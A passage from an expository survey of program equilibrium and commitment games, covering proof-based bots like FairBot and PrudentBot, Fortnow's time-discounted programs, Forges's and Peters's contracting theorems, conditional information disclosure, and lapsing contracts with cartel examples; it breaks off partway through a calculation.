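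FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 3 when it could get 4. Barász and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but exploits unconditional cooperators. Proving that the opponent defects requires an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If it were inconsistent, it would prove everything and FairBot would cooperate with everyone, so proving that FairBot ever defects requires assuming consistency.

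Programs that run their opponents also cooperate with programs that prove things about them. Suppose FairBot meets the program that runs its opponent. If FairBot cooperates, the other program does too, because it either copies FairBot or cooperates outright. A proof that the other program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, and the other program would then cooperate as well. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Oesterheld extends this result to a slightly modified PrudentBot. His program cooperates with unconditional defectors with probability $\varepsilon$, so PrudentBot must be changed to accept a proof that its opponent defects against them with high probability. The matching program defects against all of these programs.

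### Limited proofs and machine checking

An unlimited search for proofs may never end, so FairBot in its original form isn't a real program. Critch limits the search to proofs of at most $k$ characters. Using a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length, he concludes that two copies still cooperate once $k$ is large enough. According to Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), how large $k$ must be is an open problem. Levine also reports that an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026.

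Levine's survey cites *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), a machine-checked version written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. It covers all 45 pairings of nine programs, including each program against itself. The team wrote proofs of the outcomes by hand, and an automated system then proved 40 of the 45 again without help. Levine notes that the formalisation includes a version of Critch's theorem, but in a system of proof rules made for the purpose.

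In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues replaced those rules with Peano arithmetic plus names for the two actions. The Lean code, now about 159,000 lines and mostly written by AI agents, verifies that two length-limited FairBots cooperate.

When FairBot meets the program that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates. Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. The same swap turns any proof into another proof of equal length, so either both programs find the proof they are searching for or neither does. In both cases they play opposite actions, and since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot must be the one that defects.

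Other pairings remain open because a program may have to prove that another program's search failed. Suppose a program defects if it finds a proof that its opponent has one particular text, and otherwise cooperates. It will cooperate with FairBot because its search fails. To cooperate in return, FairBot needs a proof of that failure within its own length limit. Duclaux and colleagues show that finding such a proof would settle an open question about how briefly Peano arithmetic can prove that it contains no short contradictions.

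They also looked for equilibria among eight programs. For two of the pairings, they assumed that such short proofs don't exist. Some equilibria give full cooperation, one gives mutual cooperation 11 times in 18, and others give only defection. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits FairBot with probability at least 1/9. They then simulated populations that started from random mixtures of the programs and in which successful programs became more common. All of the populations reached full cooperation. With the opposite assumption about the two pairings, 95.9% did. These figures depend on which eight programs are available, and players could write many others.

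Proof search also has a practical drawback. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be hard or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas running the network is easy.

### Charging for computing time

Fortnow allows any program, including ones that never stop, but discounts payoffs for computing time. Running a program for $t$ steps multiplies its player's payoff by $\delta^t$, where $\delta$ is slightly less than 1, say $1-10^{-12}$. All payoffs in the default game are zero or more. A player whose program never stops gets 0. If only one program stops, its player gets the best payoff its action could have earned. Players may choose their programs at random, but the programs can't randomise.

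In equilibrium, each player writes a random string of bits into an otherwise agreed text. If the texts match apart from the strings, the programs combine the two strings in a jointly controlled lottery to select a pair of actions. If they don't match, the punishing program runs the deviator's program to compute its action, then plays the reply that hurts the deviator most.

Matching pennies shows how severe this can be. Each player turns a coin to heads or tails. The first gets 1 if the coins match, the second gets 1 if they don't, and the loser gets 0.

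| | Second: heads | Second: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **First: heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **First: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A punisher who can't see the deviator's choice does best to show each side half the time, which leaves the deviator with the usual minmax payoff of ½. Fortnow's punisher runs the deviator's program first. If the first player deviates, the second player's program shows the opposite side from the deviator's, so the deviator gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide which program to submit doesn't help, because the punisher runs the one that was submitted.

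Fortnow's printed formulas for this lower limit mix up the players' indices, but his proof makes clear what it must be. Once the deviator's program has produced an action $a_i$, the punisher chooses the action that minimises $u_i(a_i,a_{-i})$. The deviator can foresee this and choose the action for which that minimum is highest. The floor is therefore

$$\max_{a_i}\min_{a_{-i}}u_i(a_i,a_{-i}).$$

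This floor is never higher than the minmax payoff. In the game between the trend setter and the copier, the floor is 1 for each player, while the minmax payoff is 2. Fortnow proved that players can come as close as they like to the payoffs of any correlated strategy that gives each of them at least the floor, if $\delta$ is close enough to 1.

Szentes's proof that no contract can match the trend setter's style every time does not carry over to Fortnow's model. There, a trend setter's program that tried to work out the copier's choice and do the opposite would have to run the copier's program, which would be running the trend setter's. Neither would ever stop, and the trend setter would get 0, so the harsher punishment depends on the rule about programs that never stop. It also depends on the ban on randomising, because a deviator whose program could toss a coin while running would get ½ in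 matching pennies.

The theorem requires that both players can get more than their floor. Suppose a player can never get more than 1 and has an action that always yields 1. Reading the other program would only waste time, so she does best to play that action at once. The other player then can't expect her to do anything else.

Reducing payoffs for computation time creates an equilibrium in a game that otherwise has none. Two players each name a whole number, and the higher number wins 100, or each player gets 50 if they tie. Without programs, a player who ties or loses could always have won by naming a larger number. Fortnow's program names 1 if the other program's text matches its own. Otherwise, it runs the other program and names a number one higher. Each player gets almost 50 if both use Fortnow's program, and a player who switches to a different program gets 0.

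### Punishments an owner would regret

In the prisoner's dilemma, all of these programs punish by defecting, which is credible. Fortnow's punishment is also credible in matching pennies and in the game of naming numbers, because the reply that hurts the deviator also wins the game for the punisher.

By contrast, the program has to enforce the pirates' punishment. Once one pirate has defected, the other two have agreed to hire lawyers, which would give them 9 each. But if one of them has hired a lawyer, the other would do better to join the defector and get 14. In the game where one player sends money, the program that runs its opponent twice can also act against its owner's interests. If the second player is greedy only 10% of the time, sending the money yields $3.60 on average and keeping it yields $3, but the program still keeps it 19% of the time.

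Fortnow's general construction, like Tennenholtz's, ignores the punisher's payoff, so it would have East fight North's encroachment. Running the deviator's program can also lower the punisher's payoff. If that program never stops, neither does the punisher's, and both players get 0. An owner who could step in would stop the simulation and play any action, because Fortnow's rules would then give the owner the highest payoff possible for that action.

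## Private information when punishments can be enforced

Contracts can also pass on information, because the contract a player submits may depend on what that player knows. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a treasure that is equally likely to be in any of three places. Player 1 lives at the first place, player 2 lives at the second, and nobody lives at the third. Each player knows whether the treasure is where they live. Digging takes two people, and each player has to choose where to go without communicating.

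The players do best if each stays at home when the treasure is there and otherwise goes to the other's home. They find the treasure if it is at either home, which has probability 2/3. If it is at the third place, they swap homes and find nothing. No plan can do better, because a player whose own home is empty has to guess between two equally likely places, so either player alone reaches the right place with probability at most 2/3.

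Now suppose each player can choose between two devices. A stubborn device goes to its owner's home whatever the other device is. A flexible device goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if both are flexible. Each player picks the stubborn device if the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one otherwise.

| Treasure | Player 1's device | Player 2's device | Both go to |
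|---|---|---|---|
| First place | Stubborn | Flexible | First place |
| Second place | Flexible | Stubborn | Second place |
| Third place | Flexible | Flexible | Third place |

They always find the treasure, so neither can gain by choosing differently.

This works because both players want the same thing. Suppose instead that finding the treasure is worth 1 to each player, while a visit from the other is worth 3 to the host. If player 1's home is empty, she gets 1 with the flexible device. With the stubborn device, player 2 comes to her home whenever the treasure is at the third place, which is half the time, so she gets 1.5 on average. She would pick the stubborn device even when she has no treasure, and the plan would fail.

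### Types and the mechanism designer

A player's type is her private information, such as whether the treasure is at her home. In a Bayesian game, chance draws everyone's type from a distribution all players know. Each player then learns only her own type and chooses an action. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each player, whatever her type, does as well as she can given her beliefs about the others. An outcome function $\omega$ assigns to each combination of types $t$ the players' actions or a lottery over them.

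The natural benchmark is again a central mechanism designer who collects private reports of the players' types and gives orders that participants must obey. A player may refuse to take part, but the designer can then order the others to punish the refuser, even if doing so hurts them too.

The designer faces two constraints. The outcome function must be incentive compatible, meaning that no type gains by reporting another type $t_i'$:

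$$E\bigl[u_i(\omega(t),t)\mid t_i\bigr]\ \ge\ E\bigl[u_i(\omega(t_i',t_{-i}),t)\mid t_i\bigr].$$

In the treasure game with valuable visits, the plan fails this test because an empty-handed host gains by claiming to have the treasure.

The outcome function must also be interim individually rational. "Interim" refers to the moment when a player knows her own type but not the others'. For each player $i$ there must be a punishment $\rho_i$, which may depend on the punishers' types, such that every type $t_i$ prefers taking part:

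$$E\bigl[u_i(\omega(t),t)\mid t_i\bigr]\ \ge\ \max_{a_i}E\bigl[u_i(a_i,\rho_i(t_{-i}),t)\mid t_i\bigr].$$

A refuser has not reported a type, so the same punishment must deter all of that player's types. The refuser must also choose an action without knowing the punishers' types, which allows harsher punishments than Peters and Szentes's contracts do.

### Forges's theorem

Forges proved that commitments can replace the designer. If players commit after learning their types, their equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible, incentive compatible and interim individually rational. A payoff is feasible here if some outcome function yields it, even if that function depends on facts no single player knows. The same set of deterministic devices can support every such payoff, as in the complete-information theorem of Kalai and colleagues.

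We can see why by adapting the forms that Kalai and colleagues used. With two players, each form now contains a proposed outcome function, instead of a correlated strategy, and a reported type. If the proposed functions match, the reported types select a lottery, and the players' two numbers determine its result as before. If they don't match, both fallback actions take effect.

Suppose both players propose $\omega$, report truthfully, and draw their fallback actions from the appropriate punishment for their type. Each also draws a number uniformly at random, so the other can't bias the lottery. Reporting a different type doesn't help if $\omega$ is incentive compatible. A player who changes the proposal faces the other's fallback action and can't react to it or to the other's type, so they get no more than the punishment allows. If $\omega$ is interim individually rational, changing the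 proposal therefore doesn't help either.

The conditions are also necessary. Any type can submit the form that another type would have submitted, so in equilibrium no type can gain from another type's treatment. Any type can also decline to commit and play its best action. The other player's response can't depend on that action, so it serves as the punishment $\rho_i$ in the second condition.

Both conditions depend on when players commit. Kalai and colleagues mention an alternative model in which players commit before learning their types. A player would then compare average payoffs over all her types and might accept an agreement that some of those types would later refuse.

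Under complete information, a single play with commitments allows the same payoffs as an infinitely repeated game. This equivalence can fail when players have private information. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* covers games in which types are independent, each player's payoff depends only on their own type, and a further condition on punishments holds. In these games, commitments can achieve every equilibrium payoff of the repeated game, but the repeated game sometimes has no equilibrium.

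### Peters's reciprocal contracting

Forges's theorem concerns players who submit devices once and simultaneously. Real negotiations can involve several rounds of public offers and private messages, and an outsider may not know the rules. Colluding bidders, for instance, keep their agreements secret because collusion is illegal. In *Reciprocal contracting*, Peters (2015) therefore looked for one simple game that reproduces the equilibrium outcomes of a large class of contracting games, so that the outsider can study it instead of the real game.

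With a single designer, the revelation principle provides a similar shortcut. Any outcome that some procedure can produce in equilibrium can also be produced by asking the players for their types and giving them a reason to answer truthfully. This fails when several sellers each design a mechanism, because buyers also know what the other sellers have offered, and a seller's contract can use buyers' reports of those offers to punish a rival.

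The game in *Reciprocal Mechanisms* (2012), an earlier working paper by Peters, has two rounds. In the first, each player publicly proposes a complete plan, and privately declares a type and a number between 0 and 1. A plan specifies what every player should do for each combination of declared types and numbers, and how the others should punish any one player who proposes something else. What happens next depends on the proposals:

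- If all the plans are the same, they bind everyone, and the declared types and numbers determine the actions.
- If exactly one plan is different, the others must carry out the punishment in their common plan. The dissenter learns none of their types or numbers and is free to choose any action.
- If the proposals differ in any other way, nobody is bound.

In the second round, players can send each other non-binding messages before anyone who is still free chooses an action.

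This gives the players the same powers as the designer. Declaring a false type changes the outcome exactly as lying to the designer would. Proposing a different plan amounts to refusing to take part and triggers the same punishment. The numbers again work as a jointly controlled lottery, now among all the players. An outcome function that meets the two conditions on the designer is therefore an equilibrium. The contracts of Peters and Szentes support fewer outcomes because a player can pass on her type only through a public contract, which a deviator can read.

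An even earlier version, *On the Revelation Principle and Reciprocal Mechanisms in Competing Mechanism Games* (2011), has the players report their types after the plans are public. By then the punishers know that someone has dissented, and one of them might lie about her type to get a part in the punishment that hurts her less. Ordinary Bayesian equilibrium doesn't rule this out. In the 2012 game, the punishers declare their types before they know whether anyone will dissent.

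The 2012 game can therefore use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also requires players to choose sensibly after a deviation. But this stricter test doesn't make the punishments credible, because it applies only to players who still have a choice, and the plan leaves the punishers with no choice.

The 2012 theorem requires at least four players because the punishers may also recommend an action to the dissenter. With four players, the dissenter hears three recommendations and can follow the majority, so no punisher gains by sending a different one. With three players, the dissenter would hear only two and couldn't tell which to believe if they differed. The recommendations don't make any new outcomes possible, because the dissenter can ignore them and so they never make a punishment harsher. The 2011 version omits them and holds for any number of players.

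A folk theorem by Peters and Troncoso-Valverde relies more heavily on majorities and also needs at least four players. It builds on Yamashita's idea of a contract under which the buyers recommend an action to the seller and the seller must take the one that the majority recommends. The buyers can report that a rival seller has deviated, and each reports truthfully because a lone liar would be outvoted. According to Peters, he and Troncoso-Valverde also proved that the jointly controlled lottery works with more than two players.

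### An agreement to restrict supply

Peters illustrates the method with an auction. In this version, with invented numbers, two sellers each have one unit that is worthless to them, and two buyers each want one. A unit is worth 8 to a high-value buyer and 2 to a low-value buyer. Each buyer is equally likely to have either value, and the two buyers have the same value with probability 3/4.

All four players submit bids. The two highest bidders end up with the units, and buyers pay the third-highest bid. Ties go to buyers where possible. In the efficient equilibria that Peters describes, both units always change hands, and each seller gets at most 2.

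The sellers can do better with a plan that binds the buyers too. A lottery picks one seller to bid 9, and the other bids 2. High-value buyers bid 9 and low-value buyers bid 2. If both buyers have high values, both buy at a price of 9. In every other case only one unit sells, at a price of 2. Each seller now gets 4 on average.

It may seem odd that a high-value buyer would agree to this, since he sometimes pays 9 for something worth 8. But when the other buyer has a low value, he pays only 2. His expected gain is

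$$\tfrac34(8-9)+\tfrac14(8-2)=\tfrac34.$$

If a buyer with a high value pretends to have a low one, he gets nothing when the other buyer's value is high. When the other buyer's value is low, he has an even chance of buying at 2, so his expected gain is $\tfrac14\times\tfrac12\times 6$, which is also ¾. If he proposes a different plan, the other three bid 8 whatever their types, so he gets nothing. If a seller proposes a different plan, the others all bid 0, so that seller earns nothing. The other seller also earns nothing, so the plan may have to enforce this punishment.

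Peters found this kind of plan by maximising the sellers' profit subject to the designer's two conditions, without needing to know how the sellers would negotiate. An investigator looking for signs of collusion could use the same calculation to work out what bids to expect.

### Which contracting games this covers

The converse result holds only for contracting games that Peters calls regular. In a regular game, each player can always reach a point where they are free to choose any action without affecting what the others do. This corresponds to declining to commit in the device spaces of Kalai and colleagues.

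Matching pennies shows why this is necessary. Suppose the second player, who wins if the coins differ, has to submit a contract that names heads or tails, while the first can submit one that copies that choice. The first player then always wins. The second player can still show either side, but switching sides also switches what the first player shows. This game is not regular because the contracts in effect make the second player move first.

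Fortnow's game is irregular for the same reason, since his punishing program runs the deviator's program before choosing an action. Yamashita's game is also irregular for this reason, according to Peters. Its buyers can see exactly what a deviating seller has offered and tailor the punishment to it. In both games, players can suffer harsher punishments than the designer could impose.

In a regular game, every equilibrium meets the designer's two conditions. A player can always imitate another type, so the outcome must be incentive compatible. A player can also move to a point where she is uncommitted and then choose her best action. The others' actions at that point are the punishment, and the equilibrium must give her at least the payoff she would get against it. So with four or more players, the equilibrium outcomes of all regular contracting games are exactly those of Peters's game.

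Restricting contracts further can only shrink this set. If nobody can commit at all, the set contains only the outcomes that a mediator could achieve by giving private advice that every player wants to follow.

### Disclosing only to those who disclose

Incentive compatibility often rules out efficient outcomes. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that private information can prevent a buyer and a seller from trading even when trade would benefit both, because each has a reason to misstate what the item is worth to them. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) remove this obstacle by letting players prove their types, but only to opponents whose commitments they have checked.

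Being able to prove their type is often enough by itself to make players reveal it. If a strong country can prove its strength to a rival, it will do so to get a better deal, and the rival will conclude that any country that stays silent is weak. Economists call this unraveling. Unraveling can fail when the proof also reveals something the other side could exploit.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) adapts an example about war. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory worth 1 in total. If country 2 rejects the offer, they fight, which reduces each country's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 is equally likely to be strong or weak, and wins with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.2 if weak (these probabilities are invented).

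A strong country 2 expects 0.7 from war and a weak one expects 0.1. Country 1 could offer 0.7, which both types would accept, and keep 0.3. If it offers 0.1 instead, the weak type accepts and the strong type fights, which gives country 1

$$\tfrac12(0.9)+\tfrac12(0.2-0.1)=0.5.$$

It therefore offers 0.1, and the two countries fight half the time.

Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of its two sites is the weak point. Country 1 could then launch a sneak attack on that site, whether or not there is a war. Country 1 would gain 0.05 from the attack and country 2 would lose 0.1. Without an inspection, country 1 attacks neither site, because it would lose 0.1 if it chose the wrong one. If country 2 is strong and admits inspectors, it gets an offer of 0.7 and then loses 0.1 to the attack, which is worse for it than keeping the inspectors out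 and fighting.

With conditional disclosure, each country submits a device. If country 1's device is the agreed one, country 2's device admits the inspectors and accepts the agreed share. Country 1's device then offers country 2 a share of 0.75 if it is strong and 0.15 if it is weak, and attacks neither site. If country 1 submits anything else, country 2 discloses nothing and fights. If country 2 submits anything else, country 1 offers nothing and attacks a randomly chosen site.

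| | Strong country 2 | Weak country 2 | Country 1, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default game | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Agreement with disclosure | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Most a deviator can get | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Everyone gains from the agreement, and nobody gains by deviating. The weak country would like to claim the strong country's share, but it can't make the inspectors see a strong army. Both punishments need enforcement because country 1 loses 0.025 on average from the random attack, and country 2 has to fight even if country 1 makes it a generous offer.

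Commitments without disclosure can't prevent war here. If country 1 had to rely on country 2's word, any peaceful agreement would have to treat both types alike, because the weak type would otherwise claim to be strong. But the strong type requires a share of at least 0.65 and country 1 must keep at least 0.4, which add up to more than 1. The 2022 paper's conclusion that efficiency in this example requires conditional disclosure depends on the numbers. If the strong type won with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, the countries would still fight in the default game, but the strong type would accept 0.45 and country 1 could give up to 0.5. Giving country 2 a fixed share of 0.48 would then keep the peace without any inspection. Conditional disclosure is also unnecessary if inspectors can measure the army without learning the weak point.

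The general theorem states that the equilibrium payoffs with conditional disclosure are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. Incentive compatibility is not required because the devices respond to proven types instead of reported ones. When all the devices match, they disclose their owners' types to each other and play the agreed actions. If one player deviates, the others still disclose their types to each other but not to the deviator, so they can coordinate a punishment based on those types. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the theorem as covering all efficient payoffs, but it excludes those that leave a player below their floor. For example, giving country 1 the whole territory is efficient, but even a weak country 2 would rather fight.

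Disclosure can also help when an incentive-compatible outcome is already efficient. In another of their examples, two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids. Each firm privately knows the prize's value to it, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the ordinary equilibrium, the firms' combined payoff averages 1/3 because they spend so much on bidding. With commitments alone, they could both bid zero and let a coin toss decide, which raises the average to 1/2. If they also disclose their values to each other, the firm with the higher value can win with a token bid while the other bids nothing, and the average rises to almost 2/3.

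### Programs that disclose

These devices recognise each other by identity, so they are as fragile as the matching program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapt Oesterheld's program, which runs its opponent's program but sometimes cooperates without doing so. Their version has one routine that chooses an action and another that decides whether to disclose. Each routine runs the other players' programs to check that they disclose and play their agreed part. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, it discloses or cooperates without completing these checks. The programs share random numbers, so they all stop checking at the same depth of simulation, and the simulations end even with many players.

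This leaves deviators a small opening, because they may exploit a program that discloses or cooperates unconditionally. If $\bar u$ is the highest payoff in the game, a deviator gains at most

$$\bar u\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right),$$

which is about 2% of $\bar u$ when $\varepsilon=0.01$.

A program that others can read may reveal its owner's private information before the program determines whether to disclose it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping this information in a separate module that other players can't read. Alternatively, AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies read each other's full code and report back only the actions and disclosures that their devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the environment deletes its contents.

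## Contracts that lapse when the parties disagree

In the folk theorems of Tennenholtz, Kalai and colleagues, Forges and Peters, a contract can punish a player who deviates, even if the punishment also hurts the player who carries it out. Celik and Peters rule out such contracts in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* (final version 2016). Their contracts bind the players only if everybody submits the same terms. If one player's terms differ, all the contracts lapse, and each player is free to choose any action in the default game.

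They compare this to a couple considering marriage, who must first agree on where to live, how to pay for it and whether to have children. If they can't agree, they don't marry, and each has the same choices as before. But the discussion may have changed what they think of each other, because someone who refused to compromise may now seem an unreliable partner. Similarly, when a contract lapses, the players still know what they learned from each other's proposals.

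CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, a plain-language account of the project on the European Union's research portal, describes two limits on such agreements. Any player can refuse an agreement and return to the default game, so there are no "forced marriages". Players also can't commit to threats they wouldn't want to carry out, such as cutting their price to zero if another firm stays out of a cartel.

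### When nobody has private information

Celik and Peters wrote their theorem for players with private information, but it also covers players who have only one possible type each. These players have nothing to reveal and nothing to lie about, so the only question is whether each of them prefers the agreement to a disagreement. Suppose the default game has a single equilibrium, which gives player $i$ the payoff $e_i$. A correlated strategy $\gamma$ can then be the outcome exactly when

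$$u_i(\gamma)\ \ge\ e_i\qquad\text{for every player } i.$$

If this holds, all the players can propose $\gamma$ and carry it out with a jointly controlled lottery. A player who proposes something else makes the contracts lapse and gets $e_i$, which is no improvement. No equilibrium can give a player less than $e_i$, because anyone can propose terms that nobody else has proposed and trigger the default game.

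With enforced punishments, the floor was the minmax payoff $v_i$. The new floor is never lower, because in equilibrium each player plays a best reply to the others' strategies, which always yields at least the minmax payoff. The loss from giving up enforced punishments therefore depends on the gap between the two floors, which varies widely across games.

| Default game | Floor with enforced punishments | Floor when contracts lapse |
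|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Fight or relinquish | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Trend setter and copier | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| North and East | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Two firms with unit cost 50 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 |

In the first three games, the players lose nothing. Two prisoners can still sustain mutual cooperation, and the players of fight-or-relinquish can still agree to toss a coin for an average of 5 each, because what they would do after a disagreement is already the worst they can do to each other.

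East loses the use of an enforced threat, which would have made North hold back without payment. If the contracts lapse, North can encroach and get 3, so it won't accept the 2 it would get from holding back. (North and East move in turn, but the reasoning is the same.) If the two can make payments in the same units, East can still pay North 1 to hold back, which leaves North with 3 and East with 2.

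The gap is largest for the two firms. They sell identical goods at a price equal to 80 minus their total output, and each unit costs 50 to make. If they produce $y_1$ and $y_2$, firm 1's profit is

$$(80-y_1-y_2-50)\,y_1=(30-y_1-y_2)\,y_1.$$

Firm 1's best reply is to produce $(30-y_2)/2$, and firm 2's is to produce $(30-y_1)/2$. Without a deal, each therefore produces 10, the price is 60, and each earns 100. As a cartel, they would maximize their total profit by producing 15 between them and selling at 65, for a profit of 225. Each unit then earns 15, so they can divide the profit however they like by dividing the output.

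The minmax payoff is 0, because if one firm produces 30 or more units, the price is at most 50 and its rival does best to produce nothing. If contracts can enforce this punishment, the firms can sustain any division of the 225. For example, firm 1 could produce 13⅓ units and earn 200, while firm 2 produces 1⅔ units and earns 25.

Firm 2 would earn 100 without a deal, so it accepts 25 only because firm 1 threatens, through its contract, to flood the market. Firm 1 would not want to carry out that threat. If firm 2 refused the deal and produced 10 units anyway, another 30 from firm 1 would push the price down to 40. Firm 2 would lose 100 and firm 1 would lose 300. Even if firm 2 produced nothing, firm 1 would earn nothing from 30 units, when it could have earned 225 from 15.

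When the contracts lapse after a disagreement, this threat is no longer available. Each firm must get at least 100, so they can bargain only over the remaining 25, and the most that firm 1 can get falls from 225 to 125. The cartel survives, since both firms still prefer a share of 225 to earning 100 each. In this example, credible punishments are enough to produce an agreement that is efficient for the firms, but they can't support a very unequal one.

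The result depends on two assumptions. One is that the default game has a single equilibrium. Celik and Peters note that their analysis extends to games with several, but the possible agreements then depend on which equilibrium the players expect after a disagreement. In the custody game, suppose both people expect that the first would insist and the second would yield, for payoffs of 3 and 2. The first will then reject anything less than 3, and the second anything less than 2. The payoffs never add up to more than 5, so (3, 2) is the only possible deal. If they instead expect that each would insist with probability 3/5, independently of the other, a disagreement is worth only 1.2 to each, and they can agree on the even split, which is worth 2.5 to each.

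The other assumption is that the players get only one attempt to agree. After a disagreement, the two firms earn 200 between them while 225 is still available, so both would gain by negotiating again, but the model doesn't allow it. If it did, a firm might refuse a deal in the hope of a better offer, and the 100 it would earn in the default game would no longer measure what refusing is worth.

A similar rule works for software agents that learn by trial and error. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and decides whether to commit to them. If every agent commits, they carry out the proposals, and if any agent declines, they all choose freely. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that declines a plan to cooperate can expect the other to defect, so it gets 1 instead of 3.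 Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium under this rule, and that no other equilibrium is better for both.

Their agents don't have to come up with identical texts, because they see the proposals before they commit. Training lets each agent account for how its proposal affects the others' willingness to commit. In tests on several social dilemmas, agents trained this way earned more than agents that learned independently, agents that could sign contracts to pay each other, and agents with a mediator.

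### Two rounds of contracting

Now suppose that each player has a type that the others don't know, and that the types are independent of each other. Celik and Peters adapt the two-round game in which Peters allowed enforced punishments. In the first round, each player publicly submits a contract with two parts:

- a revelation, which is a probability distribution over the player's own types, such as "low cost with probability 0.8";
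- a list of mechanisms, which sets out, for every combination of revelations the players might make, how their actions will depend on the types they report later.

The lists have to be identical, but the revelations can differ. If the lists match, the revelations select one set of mechanisms from the list. In the second round, the players report their types to these mechanisms, along with numbers for a jointly controlled lottery, and the mechanisms determine everyone's action. If any list differs, all the contracts lapse and the players play the default game in the second round.

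A player who submits the agreed list doesn't yet know what it will require of her, since that depends on the others' revelations.

A revelation proves nothing by itself, because any type can submit any revelation. Its meaning comes from how often each type uses it. Suppose a firm is equally likely to have a low or a high cost. If its cost is low, it always submits "low cost with probability 0.8". If its cost is high, it submits this one time in four, and otherwise submits "certainly high cost". A rival who sees the first revelation can work out the probability that the cost is low with Bayes' rule:

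$$\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times\tfrac14}=0.8.$$

The revelation is therefore accurate, even though some high-cost firms submit it. Celik and Peters show that we need only consider equilibria in which all revelations are accurate in this sense, because revelations can always be relabeled to match the beliefs they produce.

The solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, as in Peters's earlier game. His contracts left the punishers no choice, but here a disagreement frees all the players to choose their actions, so each player's response must be in their own interest.

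### What a player gets by refusing

With private information, a player's payoff in the default game depends on its type and on what the players believe about each other. How much a firm produces, for example, depends on what it thinks its rival's cost is and on what it thinks the rival believes about its own cost. Let $V_i(t_i,\beta)$ be player $i$'s equilibrium payoff in the default game when $i$ has type $t_i$ and the players hold beliefs $\beta$ about each other. To work out what a player would get by refusing the agreement, we need to know what the players would believe after the refusal.

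The refusal belief $\beta_i^{no}$ is what the others believe about player $i$ after she submits a different list. In equilibrium nobody does this, so Bayes' rule can't be used to infer which types would. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium therefore allows any refusal belief, as long as all the other players share it. Because types are independent, a refusal by one player doesn't change anyone's beliefs about the rest.

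The players who submit the agreed list also affect beliefs through their revelations. A posterior is the belief that others hold about such a player after seeing the revelation. Posteriors must average to the prior, which is the belief everyone started with. In the example above, the rival assigns probability 0.8 to a low cost in five cases out of eight and probability 0 in the other three, which averages to the prior of ½. A posterior system, written $\Pi$, specifies the possible posteriors about every player and how likely each one is.

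An outcome function $\omega$ is individually rational in this model if, for every type $t_i$ of every player $i$,

$$E_{t_{-i}}\bigl[u_i(\omega(t),t)\bigr]\ \ge\ E_{\beta_{-i}\sim\Pi_{-i}}\bigl[V_i(t_i,\beta_i^{no},\beta_{-i})\bigr].$$

The left side is what the player expects from the agreement, and the right side is what she expects from refusing it, given the refusal belief the others will then hold about her. She decides before seeing the others' revelations, so she averages over the posteriors those revelations might produce.

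The players submit their contracts at the same time, so a player who refuses still sees the others' revelations before she chooses an action. If nobody reveals anything, the right side is $V_i(t_i,\beta_i^{no},\beta_{-i}^{0})$, where $\beta_{-i}^{0}$ is the prior about the other players. Celik and Peters give an example in which revelations hurt a player who refuses, even though she chooses her action with better information.

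### A cartel with hidden costs

Two firms again face a price of 80 minus their total output, and they can pay each other. Firm 1's unit cost is 48 or 56, and firm 2's is 52 or 80. Each cost is equally likely, and each firm knows only its own. If firm 2's cost is 80, it produces nothing, since the price is never above 80.

In this market, a firm benefits if its rival thinks the firm's cost is low, because the rival then expects it to produce a lot and cuts back its own output. Refusing to join the cartel is therefore least attractive if it convinces the rival that the refuser's cost is high. Celik and Peters assume that each firm draws this conclusion if the other refuses.

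Suppose firm 1 refuses, so that firm 2 takes its cost to be 56, and let $\beta$ be the probability that firm 1 gives to firm 2 having the low cost. The equilibrium outputs in the default game are

$$y_2(52)=\frac{8}{1-\beta/4},\qquad y_1(48)=\frac{16-8\beta}{1-\beta/4},\qquad y_1(56)=\frac{12-7\beta}{1-\beta/4},$$

and each firm's expected profit is the square of its output.

| Probability that firm 2's cost is 52 | Output of firm 2 if its cost is 52 | Firm 1's profit if its cost is 48 | Firm 1's profit if its cost is 56 |
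|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 256 | 144 |
| 0.5 | 9.14 | 188.08 | 94.37 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 144 | 64 |
| 1 | 10.67 | 113.78 | 44.44 |

If firm 2 reveals nothing, firm 1 keeps its prior of 0.5, and refusing is worth 188.08 or 94.37, depending on its cost. Now suppose firm 2 makes the partial revelation described earlier, which leads to a posterior of 0 with probability 3/8 and 0.8 with probability 5/8. Firm 1's expected profit from refusing becomes

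$$\tfrac38(256)+\tfrac58(144)=186$$

if its cost is 48, and

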